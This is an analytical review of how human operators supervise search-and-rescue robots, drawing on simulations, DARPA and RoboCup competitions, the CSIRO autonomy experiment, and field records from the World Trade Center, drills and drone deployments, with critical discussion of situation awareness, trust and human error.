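Wang and Lewis's simulator was good for its time. It modelled uneven ground and rollovers, and some of their robots got stuck in corners or ended up with the camera pointing at the ceiling. But wheeled robots in an indoor test arena do not have to cross wet concrete dust or squeeze between slabs, and both terms of the fan-out formula, neglect time and interaction time, depend on the ground. If rubble cut neglect time from 90 seconds to 15 and raised interaction time from 30 seconds to 60, fan-out would drop from four to 1.25, and the operator could supervise only one robot.

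A collapsed building may also have only one or two openings wide enough for a robot. Five robots queuing at the same opening would search no faster than one, even if the operator could supervise all five. Olsen and Goodrich call this kind of limit task saturation.

Simulated robots usually stay in contact with the operator unless the researchers simulate a communication failure. In a real building, the operator may be ready to help a robot but unable to communicate with it. Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delays to neglect, and by the same reasoning a lost link is neglect that the operator did not choose and cannot end. Sending someone to move an antenna or pull on a tether also takes that person away from other work, and counting only the operators at screens leaves them out. Simulations alone could not have established that one operator could supervise a whole robot team over real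 radio links, as one did for the Australian research agency CSIRO in an underground competition.

Simulations differ most from real searches in the consequences of a mistake. A participant who neglects a simulated robot for too long loses some coverage, and the experimenter can return the robot to the entrance for the next run. In a collapsed building, a robot wedged in the only passage can block the search for the rest of the day, and one that pushes on the wrong beam can injure a trapped survivor. As in the trials with one robot, victims were also far too common in Wang and Lewis's arenas for the results to show how often an operator would miss a rare survivor.

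## Competitions and field trials with autonomous robots

Physical robots fall over, get stuck in doorways and lose radio contact. Competitions let researchers watch many operators handle these problems on the same course, and organisers can also count the victims each team missed.

### Rescue contests and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

At the 2003 RoboCup, an international robotics competition, teams had 20 minutes per run to find dummies in three mock disaster sites. The easiest resembled a slightly damaged office, while in a harder one only a dummy's hands or feet might be visible. Scholtz, Young and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue*, analysed 12 runs by the top three teams. All three teams used teleoperation with one operator.

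The researchers found 52 incidents, about four per run, in which the robot could have damaged itself, a victim or the surroundings. In about half of them, an obstacle hindered the robot. They attributed every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's position, condition or surroundings. But their classification left almost no other explanation, since each team had one operator and the robots did not act autonomously.

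Operators often realised that a robot was stuck only because the video had stopped changing or the motors were revving. One operator steered through extremely tight gaps by turning a camera to watch the robot's front wheels. The researchers recorded no incidents involving victim identification, but they counted only situations that could cause damage, which would not include driving past a dummy without noticing it.

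In the 2015 final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, robots, many of them humanoid, had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and cut a hole in a wall. The organisers restricted the radio link for some tasks. Boston Engineering, which led a team of independent observers, found that success did not depend on how much autonomy a team used, although DARPA had designed the event to favour it. No robot worked without some input from an operator.

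Preparation seems to have mattered more. Well-trained teams that simulated a movement before carrying it out were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams that did not. The operator would try the movement on a 3D model of the robot, check it from several angles and then send the command. This could fail when the model was out of date, and some robots closed a hand beside a valve instead of around it.

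Differences in the robots' balance make the finding about autonomy harder to interpret. Robots that could adopt a stable stance, for example on wheels or tracks, took four of the top five places. They fell in 2.4% of their attempts at moving tasks, compared with 10.3% for the others, and teams lost ten minutes for each fall. Differences that large could have hidden a benefit from autonomy. The contest also did not require searching for a victim.

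### One supervisor underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended with a final in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, was purely a search competition. Teams sent robots into unknown tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks, ropes, helmets and warm mannequins representing survivors. A team earned one point for each object if it reported the correct type and a position within 5 m of the true one.

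Once the robots had entered, only one person could communicate with them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), an account by the winning team, explains that this rule was meant to minimise human intervention and push teams towards more autonomy. DARPA chose the number to encourage better engineering, so the contest is not evidence that one operator is the right number. Murphy and Burke instead start from what people on a rescue team need to see.

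The operator mainly directed the robots and checked what they found. *CERBERUS* (2022), the same team's paper on the earlier rounds, describes a display with a map, compressed camera images and a list of objects the software had detected. The operator approved or discarded each detection, and could also report objects that were visible in the images but that the software had overlooked. This makes it less likely that a victim is missed, but only if the operator has time to look at the images.

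Teams worried about the demands on the operator's time. The CERBERUS operator worked at several computers in the early rounds, but the team combined the main functions on one for the final. One design goal in another team's *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) was to avoid overwhelming the single operator, partly by reducing the need to switch between applications.

DARPA also limited the number of reports each team could submit, to 45 for 40 hidden objects in the final, so even a team that found everything could make only five mistakes. This discouraged guessing, but it also gave operators a reason to hold back doubtful sightings. In a rescue, a pale shape that might be a hand is worth checking even if most such shapes turn out to be plaster. Operators also learned immediately from the scoring computer whether a report was right, whereas a rescue team may have to dig for hours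 to find out.

### The CSIRO robot team

The CSIRO team tied for the highest score in the final but came second on a tie-break. Its robots explored by themselves and bid for tasks, so that each task went to the robot best placed and equipped for it. The operator could steer a robot, give it a destination, or mark an area as a priority and let the robots decide which of them would go. The team called this last option directed autonomy and found it the most effective kind of supervisory control.

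Detecting enough of the real objects meant tolerating many false alarms. For the final, the team had each robot track where it had seen a possible object, so it sent the operator far fewer candidate reports. An operator can work with a looser detector setting when a warm pipe produces one report instead of thirty.

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) first analyses four one-hour runs that the team staged in natural caves in Queensland. The operator steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours, mostly to send them to new areas. The team correctly reported only 16 of the 44 objects. Robots had detected 14 of the 16, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

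Because the operator had intervened so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed direction at all. They tested this in twelve 30-minute missions at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, which had a tunnel, buildings, ramps, loose ground and narrow passages. In each mission, three or four robots, some tracked and some four-legged, searched for 16 hidden objects, including one survivor mannequin. Two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, took turns. They could direct the robots however they liked in half of the missions, while in the other half they only launched the robots and checked the detections.

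| Result | Directed team | Undirected team |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Total distance driven | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2:24 min | 3:02 min |
| Average time from detection to review | 1:43 min | 1:08 min |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1:41 min | 0:31 min |
| Safety stops | 2 | 3 |

The directed team did better on every measure except how quickly the operator dealt with detections. Operators also reported more mental demand and effort when they directed the robots.

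Operators rarely steered the robots by hand, whichever of the reported figures is used. Robinson and colleagues put manual steering at 7.6% of mission time in one place and 1.25% in another, without explaining the difference. They also give an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, which is 6.8% of half an hour. Counting each robot's time separately would lower the 6.8%, but only to a little over 2%. The robots spent about 70% of the time in directed autonomy.

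### Where direction helped

The results for each pair of missions show that most of the difference in objects found came from one pair:

| Missions | Found by directed team | Found by undirected team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 79 |

The undirected total here is 79. The figure of 81 seems to include two objects in Mission 8 that the operator reviewed after the half hour ended.

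In three of the six pairs, direction made no difference to the number of objects found. In Mission 6, however, an obstacle narrowed a passage behind a building. A robot got through, but its software generated no task beyond that point, so it did not go on. The operator, who was not allowed to help, thought a little steering or a couple of waypoints would have been enough to keep it going. A robot also caught some temporary fencing in its tracks during that mission and had to be stopped, so the team may have missed more objects.

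This suggests that an operator is most valuable at the few places where the software gets stuck, and adds much less elsewhere. Rubble probably has far more of those places than the Brisbane course did. The low score in the caves also suggests that a 94% result on a familiar site is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on harder ground, though the cave runs differed in other ways too.

Expert direction did not guarantee full coverage either. Near the end of one directed mission, the operator noticed that the robots had not searched an entire branch of the course. After another run on the same course, an operator saw no obvious area that the team had missed, yet no team found more than 14 of that course's 16 objects in time. In a real search, the impression that no area was missed could lead a team to report a building clear with someone still inside.

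### A survivor waiting in a list

In Mission 1, the operator directed the robots, and one of them detected the survivor mannequin 43 seconds after the start. The operator first looked at the detection at 10:58, after reviewing seven other objects (two ropes, three helmets and two backpacks), and the report scored at 13:50. In Mission 2, the same operator did not direct the robots. They detected the survivor at 4:19, more than three and a half minutes later than in Mission 1, but the report scored at 7:44, about six minutes earlier.

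Directing the robots was probably part of the reason for the delayed reviews. One operator said of steering by hand, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else." But this does not fully explain the delays. In Mission 2, a rope detected at 1:16 was also not reviewed until 6:50, although the operator had no robots to direct by then.

The scoring is another possible explanation. A survivor was worth one point, the same as a rope, and Robinson and colleagues note that operators were not trying to minimise review times. A rescue team would care much more about the survivor. It could set the display to list possible people first and sound an alert, which would be much easier than making the operator faster at everything.

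Mission 1 was also exceptional. In the other five pairs, the operator took about as long to review the survivor when directing the robots (1:34 minutes on average) as when not directing them (1:39). The ten-minute delay is evidence that a long delay can happen when one person has two jobs, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen.

### How fair was the comparison?

The same operator ran both missions on the same course, with the objects in the same places, and the directed mission always came first. By the undirected mission, the operator had seen pictures of most of the objects, which would make them easier to recognise. This could explain much of the difference in review times and perhaps some of the difference in workload. It affects the comparison of ground covered less, because the operator could not use that knowledge to guide the undirected robots.

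The time from review to scoring is also hard to compare, because operators could correct an object's type or position before reporting it in the directed missions but could only confirm detections that were already correct in the undirected ones. Some of the extra 70 seconds may therefore have been spent on useful corrections. Both times would have been easier to interpret if half of the pairs had been run in reverse order and operators had had the same ability to correct reports in both kinds of mission.

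A person confirmed the finds in both conditions, so the undirected team was autonomous only in driving and exploration. The experiment did not test how well the robots would have searched without anyone looking at their pictures. After one undirected mission, an operator said that one of the images showed an object the software had not detected. If that object had been a trapped person, an operator who checked only the software's detections would have missed them.

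Every robot also had a safety observer walking behind it with an emergency stop. One operator said this made the work less stressful, because the observers could worry about dangerous situations. Nobody can follow a robot into a void, so in a rescue the operator would have to watch for danger too. Workload and the number of interventions would therefore probably be higher in a real search than in these reports.

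The researchers placed the radio relays before the missions. During the contest, robots could drop relays as they went, but the operator had to choose where because the software could not. Placing the relays beforehand removed a task that the undirected team could not have done, and probably made its robots look more independent than they were.

Five safety stops are too few to compare the two teams. The directed team had two and the undirected team had three, which is as even as a split of five can be. The stops also depended on the observers' judgement. In Mission 3, an observer stopped a robot on a steep ramp in case it fell, though it might have reached the top. Robinson and colleagues report one stop per 563 minutes of robot time for the directed team and one per 371 for the undirected team, but these figures appear to be about double the correct values. Each team had 19 robot runs of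 30 minutes, which gives one stop per 285 minutes for the directed team and one per 190 for the undirected team.

The overall averages are also uncertain, since they come from only six pairs of missions and two operators, both experts on this system. The result about narrow passages is more convincing than the percentages because the researchers could see where the robots stopped making progress, and the operator could explain what was missing.

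### Trusting the robots more

After watching the undirected missions, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less. One said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene."

Leaving the driving to the robots seems largely sound. The operators had just run the same courses themselves, so they could compare the robots' choices with their own, and the undirected robots matched the directed team's finds in half of the pairs. One operator also recalled a cave run in which people took over because they did not trust the software, and caused robots to roll over. If stepping in gains little and can cause damage, the operator's time is better spent reviewing detections.

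Watching the robots work alone might also help beginners, as one of the operators suggested. The novices studied by Jiang and colleagues often intervened when a robot had only paused. They might have waited if they had seen robots recover from similar pauses. The demonstration would need to include failures such as Mission 6, or beginners could also learn to leave a stuck robot alone.

But trust in the driving does not justify trust in the search. The software detected the survivor mannequin in all 12 missions, so these operators never saw it miss one. A complete, warm mannequin is also much easier to detect than a dusty hand. An operator who trusted the detector in a collapsed building because of the Brisbane results would be relying on evidence that does not apply there.

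Robinson and colleagues saw no complacency or disengagement among the operators, but they did not test for it. A test for automation complacency would have required making the detector fail on purpose and counting how often the operators noticed. The missions were also short, with an object to find about every two minutes on average, which made it much easier to stay alert than it would be during a day of searching empty voids.

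One operator admitted sending a few reports near the end of a mission after "being distracted by robots doing cool things," which suggests that attention could drift. The same operator said that the display gave no direct warning of a motor fault, so the only way to discover one was to check on the robot and see that it had not moved. An operator who has decided to leave the robots alone will check less often and find such a fault later. The new trust was reasonable for driving on these courses, but it could turn into complacency if operators extended it to harder ground or to deciding whether a space is empty.

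### Trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent contests score finds more realistically. The DARPA Triage Challenge, in which robots and drones locate and assess injured people, held its final in November 2026 at the Disaster City training site in Texas. According to DARPA's *systems competition*, one test gave teams 15 minutes to locate casualties autonomously and awarded more points for earlier finds. Under that rule, a report delayed by 13 minutes, as in Mission 1, would have lost much of its value. False alarms also reduced the score, so teams still had a reason to be cautious about reporting doubtful shapes.

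Teams that passed the tests at full autonomy could go on to work with medics in smoke and poor light. The score for this stage included whether medics treated severely injured people in time, which is much closer to the purpose of a rescue than counting objects. But teams received 15 bonus points if their robots ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time, so a team that could have found people faster by steering more would have had to weigh that against the bonus. The scores therefore cannot show how much autonomy is best.

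The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge simulated a tornado striking an open-air market. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports 54 casualties, some trapped in collapsed buildings and basements and others lying in the open or walking around asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won with custom-built drones and three four-legged robots. The result shows that drones and four-legged robots can work together in a large mock disaster, but not how well they found the people in the basements, who most resembled victims trapped in a void.

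The previous year's event also shows how misleading a single run can be. In the results on DARPA's *systems competition* page for 2025, the leading team, DART, scored 536 points in one run and 192 in the other. Three other teams beat it in its weaker run. The runs had different scenarios, which probably explains part of the gap, but a rescue service that watched only one run could have misjudged which team was best. Robinson and colleagues' matched courses partly avoid this problem, but each operator still had only one run in each condition on each course.

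RoboCup has also moved towards autonomy, and *SPARC* (2026) presents a standard platform for an autonomous rescue competition. RoboCup's older rescue league still tests how operators cope with a time limit. *Hector UI* (2025) points out that in some real missions, speed matters less than keeping the robot upright and working. In the contest, a team loses time if its robot tips over, but it gets the robot back and can repeat the mission. Operators who practise mainly for such contests could learn to take risks that would end a real search.

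Rescue services also can't yet buy much of what these teams use. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), by members of a German rescue robot task force, describes a significant gap between research and commercial robots in functions that reduce the operator's work, such as supervised exploration. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security had first responders in El Paso assess a commercial four-legged robot with cameras and an arm. Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) describes responders moving it remotely to inspect hazardous areas. The operator of such a robot may have to steer for most of a search, while the CSIRO experts steered for about two minutes per mission.

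## Records of real disasters and rescue drills

Researchers at a real disaster cannot hide mannequins or run the same search twice. They can only record what the crews do, and they are often part of the crew. The records begin with the first known use of robots for urban search and rescue, at the World Trade Center in September 2001.

### Eight voids at the World Trade Center

Robin Murphy led a University of South Florida team that operated robots at the site and archived the data from all the robot teams. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that rescuers called the robots out eight times between 11 and 21 September, while there was still hope of finding survivors. No robot entered the rubble on four of those call-outs. On the other four, crews inspected eight voids in total and found human remains but no survivors.

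On average, a robot spent 6 minutes 44 seconds in a void, and the longest run lasted less than 25 minutes. In one 12-hour night shift, a crew spent 13 minutes searching and most of the rest waiting. Both of its robots broke down, and two people had to fetch a spare from a convention centre four miles (6 km) away and use it for parts. The regular search teams also waited, often for a whole shift, because the pile was too dangerous to enter.

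These runs were much shorter than most of the watches in which psychologists have measured the vigilance decrement, so attention had little time to decline. But an operator might sit idle for hours between requests and then have to be fully alert almost at once. Rescuers walked away from the robots on several occasions, and the crews learned to keep the machines switched on so that they could send back a picture within two minutes of a request. None of the trials with search robots reproduced this pattern of long waits and sudden demands.

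Once the robot was inside, the operator often could not see. Mark Micire, a member of Murphy's team, analysed the videotapes and found that something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run, or more than a minute. Most voids were full of paper, and the robots often sank into it. Even with a clear picture, operators had trouble judging depth, and robots got trapped against obstacles just outside the camera's view.

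Driving a robot took two people. The robots that crews used most were the size of a shoebox and were powered through a tether, so one person steered while another handled the tether. According to Micire's analysis, the handler pulled the tether about 8 times per run to stop it tangling, and about 9 more times to help the robot over an obstacle or deeper into the rubble. Together that is more than two actions a minute, which the person steering could hardly have taken on too.

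The loss of the one wireless robot that entered the pile shows why crews accept tethers. A crane had opened a network of tunnels, and the crew had 20 minutes to explore them before the cranes started work again. The crew chose a larger, faster robot called Solem and tied a safety rope to it. The radio link cut in and out for 1 minute 40 seconds and failed completely seven minutes into the run, as the robot was on its way back. It was probably only 9 to 12 m from the entrance. The rope broke when the crew pulled on it, and nobody recovered the robot.

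### Why people steered every robot

Operators steered every robot at the World Trade Center by remote control because, according to Murphy, the surroundings were more complex than expected, the sensors were too limited, and rescuers did not accept autonomous robots.

Most of the voids were the insides of hollow steel beams, 30 by 60 cm across and more than 10 m long, that led down into the pile. A robot had obstacles above it as well as below, and might have to descend vertically. Murphy considered these conditions far harder than the standard test course for rescue robots, although fire had burned away the carpets and furniture that usually get in the way.

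The sensors could not have guided a robot through such a space. The shoebox-sized robots were too small to carry the laser scanners of the time. The Solem could estimate how far it had travelled, but the rough ground soon made those estimates useless. Thermal cameras did not help either, because the heat inside the pile would have hidden a survivor's warmth.

Third, rescue workers did not trust full autonomy, and the task force leaders decided which robots went onto the pile. They tended to choose the robots easiest to operate, and they rejected the Packbot, which was more mobile, because it was still obviously a prototype.

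The second of these reasons is now weaker, at least for voids that larger robots can enter, because those robots carry laser scanners and make maps as they go. Rescuers' trust could also grow with experience. The first reason will last longest, since better software cannot widen a 30 cm beam or clear paper out of it.

Murphy also mentions that the newer Packbot could not readily run software from an earlier version, and had no other software for driving itself. Some of the earlier software let the robot detect when it had flipped over and right itself. Other software pointed out skin colour, heat and movement to help find victims, which its developers had demonstrated at a fire training academy the year before. Murphy's team had once built a computer interface for one of the smaller robots, but it had broken and nobody had replaced it.

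In 2004, the engineer David Woods and his colleagues posed Robin Murphy's law, which states that robots in the field fall short of their intended autonomy and leave people without good ways to coordinate with them. The robots used at the World Trade Center are a good example. They lacked self-righting software and could not right themselves. Operators worked under considerable pressure because they feared that a robot would flip over where nobody could reach it. This happened only to the Solem, which the crew righted by pulling on its rope.

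It is too strong as a law. A team that never planned for autonomy cannot fall short of it, and designers could always raise their target after a success. It is more useful as advice to plan for software failure by giving the operator good manual controls and someone to hold the rope.

### Remains that nobody saw on the video

Jennifer Casper and Murphy studied how people had worked with the robots at the World Trade Center. Drawing on that study, Murphy later wrote that responders, including robot operators, sleep very little in an emergency, perhaps only in three-hour naps. They also can't help thinking about the disaster and worrying about how the robot will perform.

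The clearest record of what viewers can miss is a video from inside a steel beam. It shows three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Many task force members watched it repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Tampa, Florida, noticed the head and the hand when they reviewed the tapes later, and others confirmed the finding.

Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for search and rescue, especially when people are tired. The video shows that several people can all miss the same thing, so adding viewers is not a reliable safeguard. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because the firefighters in Florida were probably better rested but also had more time and no crane waiting to resume work. An experiment would have to vary these conditions separately, for example by showing the same tape to rested and tired crews for the same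 number of minutes.

Two out of three is also not a miss rate, since Murphy chose this picture because people had missed something in it. She points out that the total number of remains crews missed can't be counted, because nobody knows how many were there. A living person who moved or called out might have been easier to notice, but an unconscious one covered in grey dust, with only a hand showing, might have looked much the same as the remains.

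The missed remains weaken one argument for keeping a person at the controls. Operators steered the robots partly so that people could look through the cameras in real time, but this did not guarantee that they would notice what was on screen. They could correct the mistake only because the video had been recorded. Murphy recommended that every control unit be able to record and replay video, so that the rest of the team could examine a find.

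### How operators talked in the Miami drill

Disasters are rare, and researchers who attend them may also be busy driving robots, so training exercises give a closer view of operators at work. Jennifer Burke, Murphy and their colleagues observed rescue workers using teleoperated robots in a 16-hour disaster drill in Miami and analysed what the operators said to the people around them.

Burke, Murphy and colleagues, in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the coding scheme that came out of this line of research. They started from a system for analysing how air traffic controllers talk to each other. Trained raters watch the robot's video next to video of the operator, and code each statement in four ways:

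| What the raters code | Examples of codes |
|---|---|
| Who is speaking to whom | Operator to tether handler, researcher to operator |
| What the statement is about | The robot's condition, its position, the surroundings, a victim, the route, search strategy |
| Its form | Question, instruction, comment, answer |
| Its purpose | Seek information, report, confirm, express uncertainty, plan |

If an operator told the tether handler, "I think we're leaning on a pipe," a rater would code this as a comment from operator to tether handler that is about the robot's position and expresses uncertainty. The rater would code "Pull back and we'll try the left side" as an instruction about the route whose purpose is planning.

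The scheme treats some of this talk as a sign of situation awareness. Operators who report what the camera shows have presumably perceived and understood it, and if they plan, they are probably thinking about what will happen next.

In the Miami drill, operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than navigating. Burke and colleagues report that operators in this drill and a later exercise spent most of their time gathering and maintaining situation awareness. The robot's camera did not show them enough to tell where the robot was in the building, so they asked teammates who could see the site.

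Operators with good situation awareness talked more about search strategy and the robot's position than those with poor awareness. They also gave more instructions and reported more about the robot, its surroundings and the information they had gathered. This seems plausible, since an operator who says where the robot is gives a teammate the chance to correct a mistake.

It is less certain that the talk produced the awareness, because operators who already understand the scene have more to report than those who are lost. The measure also favours talkative people. If a rater judges awareness partly from what operators say, a silent operator who knows exactly where the robot is could get a low score. Pausing the search and asking every operator to mark the robot's position on a plan would be a fairer test, though rescuers in the middle of a drill might not welcome the interruption.

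*Up from the Rubble*, which draws on three disaster responses and nine field exercises, concludes that the main bottleneck is building situation awareness rather than autonomous navigation. Autonomous steering alone would not show the operator that the robot is leaning on a pipe. But autonomous driving usually depends on a map and an estimate of the robot's position and tilt, which the operator could also use. Automating the map and the tilt reading would address the problem in Miami even if a person still did all the steering.

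### Where "nine times better" comes from

Murphy claims that two responders with one robot are nine times better at finding a victim than one responder, which is the most striking figure in favour of larger crews. *Up from the Rubble* also reports this figure, comparing two operators working together with the single operator that most robotics research assumes. The claim goes back to a 2004 conference paper by Burke and Murphy.

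The studies behind that paper used teams of two people to one robot and, much as in Miami, looked at how operators talked with their teammates. Burke and colleagues describe one such exercise, held in Connecticut in 2002 with 28 robot operators. The researchers rated the operators' situation awareness and recorded what they talked about and whether they found the victim. Operators with higher awareness did better. Those who talked more with their teammates about the goals of the search had higher awareness ratings and found the victim more often.

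The comparison is between pairs that worked together well and pairs that did not. Every operator had a teammate, so there is no comparison with people working alone. The ninefold figure probably comes from these data. If so, it measures the value of good communication within a crew and is little evidence of how much worse one person would do. A second person who stayed silent might help only by handling the tether.

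The wording also leaves unclear what is nine times larger. If it is the chance of finding the victim, the less successful group must have found the victim at most one time in nine, because nine times any higher chance would exceed 100%. Researchers often report odds instead, meaning the number of successes for each failure. Suppose the less successful group found the victim one time in four, which is odds of 1 to 3. Nine times those odds is 3 to 1, so the more successful group would find the victim three times in four. That is three times as often, which is a large difference but much smaller than ninefold.

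The figure is therefore a poor basis for deciding crew sizes. Better reasons for a second person come from the World Trade Center, where somebody had to manage the tether, and from Miami, where operators relied on teammates to interpret the picture. Neither case shows that two is the right number for every robot. A robot with no tether and a good map might need less help, although the loss of the Solem suggests that somebody should probably still handle the rope.

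Burke's *RSVP* (2006) came closer to a controlled test of what a teammate adds. During training exercises in California and New Jersey, 25 pairs of rescue personnel searched for mannequins in a rubble pile. The pairs worked with and without a shared view from the robot's camera, and either in the same place or apart.

Pairs tended to find more mannequins when they shared the view, but the result was only just statistically significant, and differences between the two sites complicated it. Sharing the view did not improve the maps that pairs drew afterwards, which Burke used to measure how well they understood the search. Pairs who worked apart drew better maps than those who worked together, the opposite of what she had expected. Perhaps people who cannot point at a screen have to describe more of what they see. Nobody in this study searched alone either. The study therefore gives rescue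 teams some reason to provide a second screen, but it does not show how much a second person helps.

### Snake robots and drones since 2017

Rescue robots have changed shape since 2001, but people still steer them inside rubble. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University took a snake robot to Mexico City after the September 2017 earthquake. A person drove it through the debris, and it found no survivors. The university's searches in Venezuela, from 30 June to 3 July 2026, also relied on a human driver and found nobody alive.

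A snake robot needs some automation because no one could control each of its many joints by hand. Software turns a command such as "forward" into a coordinated movement of the whole body. The operator still chooses the direction, watches the video and decides whether a shape is a person. In the four-stage model, the robot is highly autonomous in carrying out actions but has almost no autonomy in choosing them.

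Drones flying above the rubble have been more autonomous than robots searching inside it. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in June 2021, response teams flew drones over the wreckage. Drones can map a pile without anyone steering them, but they map only its surface and cannot show whether anyone is alive in a void underneath.

The size of the void partly explains the difference. Many of the robots available in 2001 were military machines too big for the rubble. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that small robots fit, either the size of a shoebox or shaped like a snake. The four-legged and tracked robots that explored by themselves in recent competitions are much larger. They could search a damaged building with open corridors, but they would not have fitted inside the beams at the World Trade Center.

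The snake robots found no survivors, but there may have been none in the voids they searched. The result is therefore not evidence that the operators missed anyone or that an autonomous robot would have done better. Two deployments by one university are too few to separate the robots' performance from the victims' chances of survival, and no other crew searched the same voids with a different robot in either deployment.

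### Human error and tired crews

Murphy's group attributed 51% of robot failures, not of deployments, to human error, and Murphy says deployments have generally been successful. The figure also leaves out failures that people prevented, such as when a tether handler rights a flipped robot with a few pulls on the rope. Removing people would remove their mistakes but also these interventions, so the figure cannot show that a more autonomous robot would fail half as often.

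Murphy explains such errors with a model of the operator's mental capacity. Operating a robot makes three kinds of demand. Task demands come from the job itself, such as flying with an unfamiliar sensor. Perceptual demands come from having to understand a distant place through a camera, and teamwork demands come from dealing with other people and with the robot. Errors become more likely when

*task demands + perceptual demands + teamwork demands > capacity*

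A new robot or a strange building raises the left side. An emergency also lowers the right side, because operators are short of sleep, uncomfortable and worried. A crew can therefore make mistakes on a mission it has flown many times without trouble. This is the model's most useful prediction, because a team leader might otherwise assume that a tired crew can safely do a routine job.

Murphy presents the model as a metaphor and gives no units for these quantities. The model is also simpler than the theory it builds on, Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which two tasks interfere less if they use different mental resources. An operator can often listen to a teammate while watching a screen more easily than watch two screens, but if each task is equally hard by itself, a single total would be the same in both cases.

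Murphy tests the model against two drone deployments in 2018, at the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii and after Hurricane Michael in Florida. At Kilauea, the crew made 28 day and 16 night flights in six days. They worked within about 400 m of the volcano, where the noise was deafening, and often had to wear respirators. One stretch of work lasted more than 24 hours.

The hardest flights were on the first night. The pilot had a new thermal camera, had not flown that model of drone for over a month, and had to take off near power lines that were hard to see. On the second flight, electromagnetic interference made the drone change direction at random, but the pilot completed the mission. The errors came two and three days later, during routine work. The crew had to repeat a mapping flight twice, and a drone hovered without taking pictures because of an old altitude limit. Murphy says that only the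 crew's physical condition had changed by then.

The order of events fits the model, since the difficult flight succeeded and the easy ones went wrong. But Murphy did not measure anyone's sleep or alertness, and a well-rested pilot might also have forgotten the altitude limit, because people can be less careful with a routine job that seems easy.

Hurricane Michael fits the fatigue explanation less well. The crews had a more predictable schedule, working from early morning until sundown, and flew 80 flights over four days. Several squads mislabelled their data, which a data manager corrected. Two squads' drones also nearly collided, arguably because of the most dangerous mistake in either deployment. One of the two squads was inexperienced, and having six squads flying nearby made an overlap possible. Fatigue probably contributed, but inexperience and poor coordination explain the near-collision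 at least as well.

Murphy suggests that the effects of an emergency on people's bodies and minds may be the primary source of human error. The evidence covers two deployments and four kinds of error, which is too little to support a stronger claim. Both deployments also involved drones in the open air. A drone pilot has to watch for power lines and other aircraft, while the operator of a ground robot has to work out which way is up, so the balance of errors could be different in rubble.

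Murphy also objects to automation that takes over only when the operator is exhausted. The operator may not trust the handover, and supervising the automated function could further burden someone with little capacity left. She argues that robots should use such functions all the time, and asks why anyone would keep them for emergencies if they were good enough to replace a person. This objection is a serious one for controllers that take over when they classify the operator as distracted. A team could partly address it by using the controller in every exercise, so that operators are used to the handover before a disaster.

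### When the design invites the error

Anyone counting failures by cause needs a rule for assigning fault, because "human error" is often just the last thing that happened before the failure. At Kilauea, the pilot forgot to reset the altitude limit, but the software also kept a limit from a different location, accepted a flight plan the drone could not carry out within that limit, and left the drone hovering until the pilot found the right menu.

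In a similar case on the World Trade Center tapes, experienced operators spent about 10% of their runs with the small robots adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera corrected its own brightness and cancelled out the change. Murphy classes this as operator error. The operators explained that they were trying anything that might give them a better view. The poor picture is a better explanation than operator error, because several skilled people made the same pointless adjustment.

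For another 8.9% of an average run, the robot was either stuck on top of rubble or in the wrong shape for the ground. Murphy counts these as slips, meaning that the operator tried to do the right thing but did it badly, but she attributes them to a lack of sensors and to poor interfaces. The small robots had no tilt sensor, so the operator had to judge from the video whether the robot was level. Murphy therefore treated many operator errors as design problems in 2004, which a later reader who sees only the 51% figure could easily miss.

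One way to tell a design problem from a human one is to ask whether another competent, rested operator would probably have made the same mistake with the same equipment. If so, replacing or retraining the operator will not help much. By this test, the headlights and the altitude limit look mainly like design problems. The mislabelled data at Hurricane Michael looks more like a human problem, since the squads did not follow the set procedure, though software could have filled in some of the labels.

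Sometimes the fault lies entirely outside the crew. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, a drone manufacturer issued a mandatory software update with a dangerous bug. If the bug had gone unnoticed and caused a crash, the crash might well have been recorded as pilot error.

The missed remains don't fit clearly into either category. A sharper picture might have helped, but the firefighters in Florida found the head and the hand on the same tapes. Software that marked possible body parts might have drawn the first viewers' attention to the head and hand, or it might have marked only the torso and made everyone more confident that nothing else was visible.

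The errors at Kilauea also show how human error shifts when a robot becomes more autonomous. Both occurred while people were preparing or running an automated mapping flight. Nobody was steering, so the mistakes happened in the settings and the transfer of data, where they may not be visible until the flight is over. Likewise, the operator of a search robot that explores by itself would not cause collisions by steering, but could still make mistakes in the setup. If someone set the robot's victim detector too strictly before it entered a void, it could miss victims without any sign of a problem on the screen.

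### Accounts by the people who brought the robots

Most of these records come from a small group of researchers who also supplied and operated the robots. Murphy ran one of the teams at the World Trade Center, archived the tapes, supervised the research based on them and wrote the history. This gave her access that no outsider had, but it also means the people who judged the robots' performance had worked for years to get rescue services to use them.

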